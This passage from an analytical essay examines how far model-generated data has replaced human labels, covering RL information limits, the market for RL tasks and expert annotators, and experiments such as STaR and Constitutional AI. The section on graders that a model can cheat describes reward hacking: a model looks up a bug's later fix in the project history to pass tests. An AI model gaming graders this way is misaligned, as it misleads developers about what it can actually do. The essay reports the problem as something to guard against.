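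However, in the more recent *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. All eight could recognise a new fact as true before they could recall it. They also found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with old stock prices and basketball scores. So a gap between recognition and recall can exist for facts, at least for those a model has seen only a few times in training.

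I don't think this shows that self-training works for facts, because Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidate answers, while a model in self-training has to come up with its own. A model that can recognise the name of the cure but never produces it cannot select it. Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as true, so they would be poor at filtering out outdated information.

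### How far the filter sets the limit

Gwern disputed harsimony's claim that the filter sets the limit, and thought it more useful to ask where the new information comes from. In Go there is hardly any filter, because a program can get everything it needs by playing out games under the rules. Where there is no such source, Gwern expected a single boost, "a trick that only works once." On this view, a language model contains many competing ways of doing a task, and training on majority answers strengthens the better ones. Once the best one dominates, further training of this kind achieves little.

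harsimony replied that in Go the opponent is the filter. Against an opponent who moves at random, a beginner soon wins every game and stops learning. Against a superhuman opponent, the beginner loses every game and learns nothing either. Playing against a copy of oneself works because the opponent is always about equally good.

Gwern replied that this depends on what the learner sees. If it sees only who won, harsimony is right. But a learner that sees the superhuman opponent's moves gets about 80 examples of excellent play in every lost game. The limit therefore comes from all the information that reaches the learner, not just the filter's output. This makes little practical difference for PaLM, since the vote was its only feedback.

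### What an outside check adds

An outside check breaks the chain on which the inequality depends. If S is a signal from a test, a person or a proof checker, Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

The extra term is the information about X that the signal provides and the weights did not already contain. In the three-answer example, a check is enough to find the right answer to the question on which the model's most common answer was wrong. The right answer comes up in 30 percent of attempts, so the model will produce it after three or four tries on average, and the check will identify it.

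A right-or-wrong verdict can contain at most one bit, and it contains that much only if the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is about 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90 percent and 0.08 bits at 99 percent. An expected verdict isn't very informative.

Reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than pretraining does. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The verdict on each attempt carries at most one bit, so the verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, about two thirds of a megabyte. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, which would come to some 44 trillion bits for R1-Zero's base model. The same essay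 estimates that reinforcement learning on long tasks can yield less than one bit per million tokens the model writes.

Yet those few bits were enough for R1-Zero's large gains in competition mathematics. Thinking Machines also found that reinforcement learning needs very few trainable parameters. When it trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, adjusting only about 3 million added parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion.

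*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that the bits a model gets from reinforcement learning teach it so much because they are all about the task. Every verdict on an attempted solution bears on whether the model can solve an equation, but most of what it learns from predicting a web page does not. Li and colleagues make a related point about imitation. If a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, a model that learns to copy a particular one uses up to 10 bits to identify it, and those bits don't make it any better at solving problems.

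The essay also explains why this can't continue indefinitely. A few well-chosen bits of information are enough when the model can almost do the task, but they could never teach it a language from scratch. A model learns almost nothing from tasks it always fails, so developers first train it on similar material until it succeeds often enough to learn from the verdicts on its attempts.

Li and colleagues therefore see the capacity to verify outputs as the scarce resource. Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where checks are easy and reliable. For open-ended writing or delicate safety questions, the available judges are less reliable and may drift along with the model they are supposed to correct.

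## The case that human work moves from writing answers to building tasks and checks

Many people who build, sell or buy training data hold a commercial version of Li and colleagues' view that checking is the scarce resource. They argue that once a model writes its own attempts, a company has much less need to pay for answers. It needs many varied tasks, each with a grader the model cannot cheat, and people still have to build most of them.

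In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that developers have to build most reinforcement learning (RL) tasks from scratch. For pretraining, developers could use text already on the internet, but nobody has yet assembled a comparable collection of RL tasks. The supply of tasks matters because so much progress now depends on RL. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so about 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining.

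Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for an early 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They call creating tasks a key bottleneck and warn that without good tasks, developers may waste much of the compute they add to reinforcement learning. If so, the 2022 commenter was right that models could take over writing worked solutions, but developers may lose some of the time they saved while they wait for tasks.

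### One task on an imitation website

Barber and Denain give the example of an RL environment built around a copy of Airbnb. The environment consists of the simulated site, with realistic listings, prices and filters, and the actions the model can take, such as clicking and typing. Each task pairs an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city for certain dates, with a grader that checks the model's choice against the correct listing. The model learns from its own scored attempts, so nobody has to demonstrate a search.

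One copied website can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, an environment more often contains a single task, because setting up another environment takes little work. A typical environment is a software project frozen at a moment when a bug makes some of its tests fail. The model tries to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests.

As with DeepSeek's questions, a task that the model always or never solves gives it no differences in score to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is 28 percent with 16 attempts, 73 percent with 64 and 92 percent with 128. Developers can therefore still use a very hard task if they run more attempts at it.

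One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time, which would require the developer to keep adding harder ones. Some tasks that the model never solves are worth keeping because it may learn to solve them later in the same training run. But a pass rate of zero can also mean that the task is impossible. To rule that out, a seller can ask a second annotator to solve it without seeing the answer, which means a person still writes a solution.

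### Graders that a model can cheat

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One researcher described how models cheat on programming tasks. The tasks often come from real projects in which somebody later fixed the bug. If the copy of the project still contains its later history, the model can look up the fix instead of working it out, and still pass the tests and get full marks.

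Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at such a task, solves it honestly twice and looks up the fix six times. The grader gives all eight of those attempts a 1 and the other 56 a 0. By DeepSeek's formula, each of the eight then gets a score of about +2.6. Since six of the eight looked up the fix, training reinforces that more than honest solving. The model may then solve fewer tasks honestly than it did before training, even as its measured pass rate goes up.

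A seller can close this loophole by deleting the later history, but the next model may find a different one. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that a task needs a great many rounds of checking for reward hacking. Barber and Denain add that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that it was still a top concern.

Graders can also be too crude even when the model doesn't cheat. A researcher pointed out that many fixes may pass a project's tests, although an experienced engineer would prefer some to others. Training on the tests alone doesn't teach the model that preference.

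This problem probably gets worse as demand moves into new fields. Mathematics was one of the first fields, but one interviewee thought demand for it might be shrinking, and a founder said the skills carry over less well to other work. Demand was growing for office tasks, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making slides from a short description. A program can check a customer record, but slides need a judge with some taste, and a model may learn to please the judge without making better slides.

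### What the tasks cost

Kourabi and Patel say a simple imitation of a website costs about $20,000 and report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Faithful copies of complicated products cost far more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging program.

The tasks cost extra. Several interviewees agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 each, with rare and very complex software tasks reaching $20,000. The environment can make up a large part of the total cost. Spreading a $300,000 replica over 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, so a task priced at $500 costs the developer $1,500. The developer can reduce this by reusing the replica for later models. Sellers charge about four or five times as much for exclusive rights, because they can't offer the same task to competitors.

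Interviewees said the hard part was producing more tasks without letting quality fall. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was not. Another founder said this was the only thing keeping the company from earning more. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies worried about contractors using language models to do the work. If that is common, developers are paying human rates for some data that models produced.

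There are also many bad environments. One researcher complained that sellers use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. So even though Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 vendors, good tasks aren't necessarily easy to get.

### The argument against cheap tasks

The company Mechanize has made a more general argument for spending heavily on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from what it costs to train a model on one. They assume that each attempt will soon run to 500,000 tokens, that the model makes 64 attempts, and that a developer could otherwise sell the same computing to customers at $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time:

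500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Developers use a task more than once, in experiments as well as in the final training run. If they use it five times, the compute for that task costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on a task that will use that much compute.

The case for expensive tasks gets stronger as attempts get longer, because compute becomes a larger share of the total cost. With $2,400 of compute, a $100 task costs $2,500 in all and a $1,000 task costs $3,400. The second total is 36 percent higher, so the expensive task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36 percent more from it. When Erdil and colleagues wrote, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which puts the compute for five uses at $480. The totals are then $580 and $1,480, so the model would have to learn about two and a half times as much from the expensive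 task.

It also depends heavily on the number of attempts. Erdil and colleagues attribute the figure of 64 to DeepSeek-R1's training, but DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, and Barber and Denain's interviewees spoke of 64 or 128. Prices have also changed. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, lists $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The table repeats the calculation with these numbers, keeping the 500,000 tokens and the five uses.

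| Attempts per use | At $10 | At $15 | At $20 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $400 | $600 | $800 | $2,000 |
| 64 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $3,200 | $8,000 |
| 128 | $3,200 | $4,800 | $6,400 | $16,000 |

The list price is the right measure only while a developer could sell the computing to someone else. That seems a fair assumption for 2026, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. It would be unlikely to do that if it had idle chips.

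The weaker premise is that spending more on a task makes it better. Erdil and colleagues don't measure how much more a model learns from a $1,000 task than from a $100 one. Mechanize also builds and sells environments, so it stands to gain if developers accept the argument. That is a reason to want evidence from a buyer about whether higher spending improves quality, though not a reason to reject the arithmetic.

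In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues forecast that developers would be spending a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. A few months later, Barber and Denain found a range of $200 to $2,000, which was still mostly below that forecast, although the upper end was close.

### Tasks taken from existing work

Erdil and colleagues also predicted that developers would turn away from automatically generated tasks. But Kourabi and Patel expect that, for programming, the leading developers use automated pipelines like the one behind SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks drawn from the code-sharing site GitHub.

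That pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to some 30,000 projects. It keeps those that resolved a described problem, entered the main version of the project and added or altered tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests before and after the programmer's change. At least one test has to fail before the change, all the failing tests have to pass after it, and no test that passed before may fail. Only 21,336 tasks survive, fewer than one in twenty, but nobody has to write them one at a time. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. (Developers can get more by having a model put new bugs into working code.)

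This is a real problem for the claim that more tasks require more paid human work. But the pipeline still depends on human work. Programmers had already written the code, described the bugs, fixed them and written the tests for their own purposes. In Forethought's terms, automation eases a shortage of quantity where people have left such a record. It does much less for coverage, because people in other fields, such as accountants and nurses, don't publish hundreds of thousands of finished jobs, each with an automatic test.

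So the argument for expensive, hand-built tasks is stronger in fields where no such archive exists. In those fields, according to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers build the environment, while finance professionals, doctors or lawyers devise the tasks and decide what counts as a good result. The experts often write these criteria into a rubric, which a model can apply to many attempts. Some companies have models write the rubrics too, but Kourabi and Patel report that developers still mostly used human ones.

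The move from answers to tasks is incomplete, even among these experts. Kourabi and Patel say that contractors also write expected solutions, sometimes with full explanations, and in some cases grade the model's work themselves. Barber and Denain heard that supervised fine-tuning was growing for some skills, such as using software tools while reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning can teach such a skill from one good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader and a mixture of successes and failures.

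### The market for experts

If human work has moved rather than disappeared, developers should still be paying for a lot of it. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, is one indication of how much. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from makers of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and agents. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

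About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese technology outlet's summary of The Information's report. That would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56 percent by 2030. If the forecast is right, revenue will become a steadily worse measure of how much Mercor pays for human work.

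Growth continued in the second half of the year. Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-founder, said that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). That figure is one month's revenue, about $170 million, multiplied by twelve, so it is not comparable with the revenue for the half-year. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October.

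*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced Mercor's $750 million funding round on November 10. Investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Employees sold shares as part of the round, and Mercor has not disclosed how much of the money was new capital. Foody, who sells specialised knowledge, argues that demand for it grows as models become more capable, which is the view discussed in this section.

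Foody also writes of more than five million experts in the company's network who get paid to train models, but most of them must do little or no paid work at any given time. If Mercor had divided the $410 million equally among five million people, each would have received about $80 for half a year.

Mercor began by recruiting people and now also sells simulated workplaces. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which had spent two years copying hundreds of office applications for AI agents to practise on. Mercor hopes to find customers outside the AI industry and, according to 茄子, expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Model makers' payments could still grow over that period if other customers' payments grow faster. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes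 to win Chinese model developers as clients.

The advertised pay is far higher than one would expect for ordinary crowdwork. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. These rates come from recruiters' advertisements, so the average contractor may earn much less.

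### From crowdworkers to experts

Scale AI, which supplied some of the contractors for InstructGPT, shows how demand shifted towards workers with particular skills. It grew by organising hundreds of thousands of people around the world to label examples for uses ranging from driverless cars to online shopping and language models. But in early 2024, according to *Who's making the most money in AI?*, it asked Mercor, then a small staffing company, for 1,200 software engineers.

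Scale later lost much of its business with AI developers. Kourabi and Patel attribute this to Meta absorbing most of Scale in 2025. Several of Meta's competitors then largely stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were buying. Some were already moving to other suppliers, such as Surge. On this account, the lost business isn't a sign that models had replaced Scale's crowd.

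This also affects how to interpret Mercor's growth, because some of its new business must be work that would once have gone to Scale. Mercor's revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026 is still less than Scale earned in an average half of 2024, when Scale's annual revenue was more than $1.4 billion. Surge was also larger than Mercor for a time, and Kourabi and Patel believed its annual revenue was close to $1 billion in January 2026. Measuring the growth of the whole market would require counting all the suppliers, along with the teams that developers employ themselves. OpenAI was building such a team in early 2026 to avoid paying the suppliers' margins.

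PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so most participants are not experts. Data annotator also ranked fourth on a LinkedIn list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. This suggests that models have not made human annotation obsolete, though the job title covers both lawyers who write rubrics and people who draw boxes around cars.

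### Spending on people and spending on compute

Developers spend far more on compute than on any of this work. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. These figures suggest a ratio of about one to nineteen, though they come from different companies and Anthropic's eventual spending may differ from the budget it discussed.

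Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which draws on the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes gives no matching figure for training data, so this comparison uses Mercor's revenue as a proxy. In the same six months, all the model makers together paid Mercor about $560 million, roughly 6 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure.

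That comparison is inexact because Mercor is only one supplier, and Anthropic's compute bill covers answering customers' requests as well as training. Still, the difference is too large for accounting to explain. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that compute is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Sacra puts it at $9.9 billion in the third. Anthropic has also committed to far larger future payments. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a total of $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months.

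OpenAI's accounts look similar. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These numbers come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited figures.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that spending on tasks and spending on compute would rise in proportion, and the figures for 2026 are roughly consistent with that. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs were 3.8 times those of a year earlier, and Mercor's revenue was about 3.4 times its average half-year in 2025. But Mercor grew unusually fast for a supplier and had picked up some of Scale's former customers. If the rest of the market grew more slowly, spending on human data may have fallen relative to compute.

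Human data may still be important even though it gets a small share of spending, because spending reflects only what developers manage to buy, and they may want much more. If paying twice as much got them twice as many good tasks, a company with a $19 billion compute budget would have good reason to do it. Developers may spend so little because they already have enough tasks, or because extra money mostly buys bad ones, as the complaints about quality control suggest. Some of those complaints come from sellers, who have an interest in making good tasks sound rare, but researchers on the buying side made them too.

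Prices might help decide between these explanations. If developers were desperate for tasks, they would probably bid up the price quickly, as Anthropic did for short-term compute. A typical ceiling of $2,000 in early 2026 doesn't look like desperation. However, developers can't easily tell a good task from a bad one before training on it, so they may hesitate to pay more even when they badly need good tasks.

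### What rising spending can show

Developers pay more for human data every year, but that alone doesn't show that models can't replace it. In an example with invented numbers, a developer first buys five million hours of ordinary crowdwork at $20 an hour. Later it spends 60 percent more, for one of two reasons.

| | Crowdwork at $20 an hour | Expert work at $150 an hour | Total hours | Spending |
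|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 million hours | none | 5 million | $100 million |
| Models fail to replace crowdworkers | 8 million hours | none | 8 million | $160 million |
| Models replace most crowdwork and demand for experts grows | 0.5 million hours | 1 million hours | 1.5 million | $160 million |

The developer spends the same in both cases, but it uses more human labour than before in one and less than a third as much in the other. To tell the cases apart, one needs to know the hours, the rates and the kind of work as well as the revenue.

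The available evidence on pay and kinds of work favours the second explanation, at least in part. Recruiters advertise professional pay, the suppliers hire lawyers and engineers, and much of those people's work is writing tasks and rubrics. This evidence doesn't show how much simple crowdwork has disappeared. Demand for experts could have grown while the amount of ordinary annotation stayed the same, a possibility worth keeping open because 70 percent of Prolific's participants are not experts. To settle the question, we would need to compare how many hours of ordinary annotation developers buy now with how many they bought in 2022. Even a large fall wouldn't prove that self-generated data was the cause, since developers might have stopped needing that kind of label.

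Developers' budgets have also grown enormously. AP reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier. A company growing that fast will buy more of almost everything, including things it could partly do without. Judging what self-generated data has saved would require comparing a company's current spending with what it would have spent if models couldn't write their own attempts, which could easily have been several times more.

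For the 2022 forecast, delays matter more than spending. A developer that pays twice as much to have twice as many experts working at once may get its tasks sooner. One that spends very little may still lose months rebuilding a grader that turned out to be easy to cheat.

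## Which human labels model output has replaced in experiments

A controlled experiment can show how much human work models have taken over, which spending can't. Researchers train one copy of a model on labels from people and another on labels from a model, and compare the two. Ideally both copies see the same questions equally often, so that only the source of the labels differs. Few experiments are that well controlled, and most of them used models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

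### Instructions and their answers

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tried to replace both the human-written instructions and the human-written answers in fine-tuning data with model output. They started with a pool of 175 human-written tasks. To get a new instruction, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two written earlier by GPT-3, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input for the new instruction, such as a paragraph to summarise, and then the answer.

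For classification tasks, writing the input before the label produced data skewed toward one label. When the instruction was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without any. The team therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

A new instruction entered the pool only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already there. Other rules removed instructions that were too long or mentioned images, and outputs that repeated the input. None of these rules could detect a wrong answer. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every one a person had written.

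One of the researchers checked by hand 200 examples that GPT-3 had generated. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of them and the input was suitable in 79 percent, but the output was acceptable in only 58 percent.

Training on its own examples still raised GPT-3's score on the main benchmark from 6.8 to 39.9. The benchmark scores, from 0 to 100, how far a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on a sample of T0's human-labelled data scored 37.9. GPT-3's starting score was so low partly because it wrote repetitive text and didn't stop at the right point. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning what an answer looks like, which a model can pick up even from wrong answers.

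Human data did better when it resembled the test. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the benchmark's own training tasks gave a score of 49.5, and adding the self-generated examples raised this to 51.6. In a separate test, people wrote 252 new instructions on matters such as email and programming, then graded the models' responses. The self-trained model came within 5 percent of the early InstructGPT model, but later InstructGPT models were stronger.

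Two further experiments show that the generated answers were weaker than the generated instructions. Performance almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions, so more data of the same quality would have added little. But when the team kept the instructions and had a late InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, the fine-tuned GPT-3 did 10 percent better. As with Alpaca, the better answers came indirectly from people, because InstructGPT was trained on human labels.

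Later projects, including *REFINE-AF* (2025), started from the same 175 human-written tasks. *REFINE-AF* used Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and took about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions, so self-generated data can be slow to produce, at least for a team with little hardware.

### Worked solutions

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write solutions to questions with known answers. The prompt contained a few worked examples (ten for one benchmark). They kept every solution that ended in the right answer. When GPT-J failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for a solution again. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on all the kept solutions, with the hints removed, and used the new version to write the next batch.

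One example question in the paper is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a mouth, a fruit market and a grocery cart. If the prompt marks the cart as correct, the model only has to explain that groceries go there before the customer pays. Reasoning backwards from the answer is easier than finding it, and it lets the model learn from questions it would otherwise have failed.

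On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with worked examples in its prompt, 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on final answers alone, and 72.5 percent with STaR. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, had scored 73.0 percent after fine-tuning on final answers. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the three GPT-J scores were 3.1, 5.8 and 10.7 percent, in the same order, so STaR helped but the model still got most problems wrong.

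Those scores compare STaR with training on bare answers. The team also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank STaR's explanations against human ones for the same CommonsenseQA answers. The crowdworkers were 74 percent more likely to prefer STaR's. Zelikman and colleagues think this reflects how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and they don't take it as a sign of human-level reasoning. The human explanations came from a crowdsourced dataset, which is a low standard but the right one for a forecast about replacing crowdworkers.

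In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) compared model-written and human-written solutions as training data. They used Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. The team checked the mathematics solutions against an answer key and the programs against a set of tests. They kept up to ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, then fine-tuned the original model on those solutions and repeated the process.

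The largest model, PaLM 2-L, gained 6.3 percentage points in mathematics and 6.4 in programming. Smaller versions gained 5.9 and 5.6. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions did substantially worse, especially for PaLM 2-L, but the comparison wasn't quite fair because the model had supplied up to ten solutions per problem and people had typically supplied one.

The team therefore ran a stricter test on the roughly 5,000 mathematics problems for which they had at least one correct model solution. They trained one copy of the model on one human solution to each problem, and another copy on one randomly chosen model solution to each. The copy trained on model solutions still did better. No published experiment comes much closer to changing only the author of the label.

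Singh and colleagues suspect that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble its own writing. But the smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from human ones. PaLM 2-L's solutions also helped it more than its own did, probably because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the problems. The model had no correct solution for the remaining third or so of the problems, so only human solutions were available for those.

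People also supplied all the problems, answers and tests. Singh and colleagues admit that each new kind of task would need its own collection of problems and way of scoring attempts. A collection doesn't have to be enormous, since 1,000 mathematics problems gave significant gains.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer can let bad reasoning through, and more gets through when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of its attempts and guesses on the rest.

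| Type of answer | Sound solutions kept | Lucky guesses kept | Share of kept solutions that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number, almost impossible to guess | 50 of 100 | about 0 | about 0% |
| One of five options | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 17% |
| Yes or no | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 33% |

Zelikman and colleagues say their method struggles with yes-or-no questions, and they had no good way to filter out lucky guesses. Even on multiple-choice questions, GPT-J sometimes gave no reason for its choice beyond asserting that the option had the property in the question.

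Researchers disagree about how to collect more correct solutions without also collecting more that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues, who used GPT-J, gave the model hints because sampling more varied attempts had produced too many of these flawed solutions. Singh and colleagues, who used PaLM 2, sampled varied attempts because hints had caused the same problem in their early experiments. The choice of model may explain the disagreement, since GPT-J reasoned far less reliably than PaLM 2 and a larger share of its varied attempts would have been right by luck.

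Training on filtered solutions can also harm a model's calibration, which is the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Accuracy scores don't measure calibration, but *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR's approach often harms it.

### Long reasoning without examples to copy

Human labels for reasoning can be very expensive. *On-Policy Self-Training* cites one mathematics dataset for which people labeled about 800,000 steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason at length using only final answers, without step labels or worked solutions to copy.

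That result shows a strong base model can do without the worked solutions, but it doesn't measure whether the model would have learned more from excellent human solutions. The evidence from PaLM 2 suggests that it would not have learned more from ordinary human solutions.

DeepSeek replaced people's reasoning with a check on the answer when training for correctness, but brought annotators back for R1 to make the reasoning read more naturally.

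### Preferences between answers

There is no answer key for which of two replies is kinder or more useful. When experiments replace a person's preference, they usually use a model's, so it matters how closely the two match.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the harmfulness labels that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers with model output. They wrote 16 principles in plain English and used them in two stages. In the first, a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful answered a request meant to provoke a harmful answer. It then criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model's first answer recommends an app, its criticism is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten answer advises against getting into the wifi. The team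 repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per request and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request. Another model, given both answers and one of the principles, assigned each answer a probability of being the better one. These probabilities replaced human rankings in training a reward model. The rest of the training was the same as in ordinary RLHF.

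The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons labeled by a model, all about harmlessness, and 135,296 labeled by people, all about helpfulness. Model labels made up 57 percent of the total. People wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, and a model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing examples.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The test favoured AI feedback, though, because it used a different standard from the one behind the human labels. When Anthropic collected its human harmlessness labels, crowdworkers often rewarded evasive replies, such as a flat refusal to answer. By the time of the test, Anthropic was telling crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained the objection.

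AI feedback can be quicker to revise than human labels, because a team can edit a principle in minutes, while new human labels might take weeks to collect. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any provocative request. Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles, which seemed to help.

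### How close AI preferences come to human ones

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model labels more directly. The team started from a small PaLM 2 model with supervised fine-tuning only, trained versions of it by the same procedure on either human preference labels or labels from a large PaLM 2 model, and had people judge the results. The large model labelled each pair of answers in both orders, and the team averaged the two labels, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

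| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred the result to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: the same measure | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: share of harmless replies | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained with AI feedback 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful conversation. Lee and colleagues estimate that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

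The AI labels still depended partly on human ones. For each task, the team tested different wordings of the labelling prompt on 3,000 to 4,000 examples that people had already labelled, and chose the wording that produced the closest agreement with those labels. A company starting on a new task would need to collect some such examples before it could trust its AI judge.

The judge was also much larger than the model in training, which makes this mostly distillation. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary task with a judge of the same size as the model, and people preferred the result to the starting model 68 percent of the time, only slightly less than with the large judge. They also tried dropping the reward model and having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Instead of taking a single number, they averaged over the judge's probabilities:

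s(y | x) = Σᵢ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5. For helpful conversation, the judge was the same model that training started from, and people preferred the trained version 66 percent of the time. That run used no new human preferences and no stronger model, although the starting model had already learned to follow instructions.

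Later results are less uniform. *RLTHF* (2025) compared human labels with labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For summaries, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a win rate of 59.2 percent, close to the 60.2 percent from human labels, while labels from the cheaper GPT-4o mini gave 56.4 percent. On Anthropic's data for helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o's labels gave only 49.2 percent, compared with 55.7 percent from human labels. So the quality of the labeling model matters, and a result for summaries may not hold for conversation.

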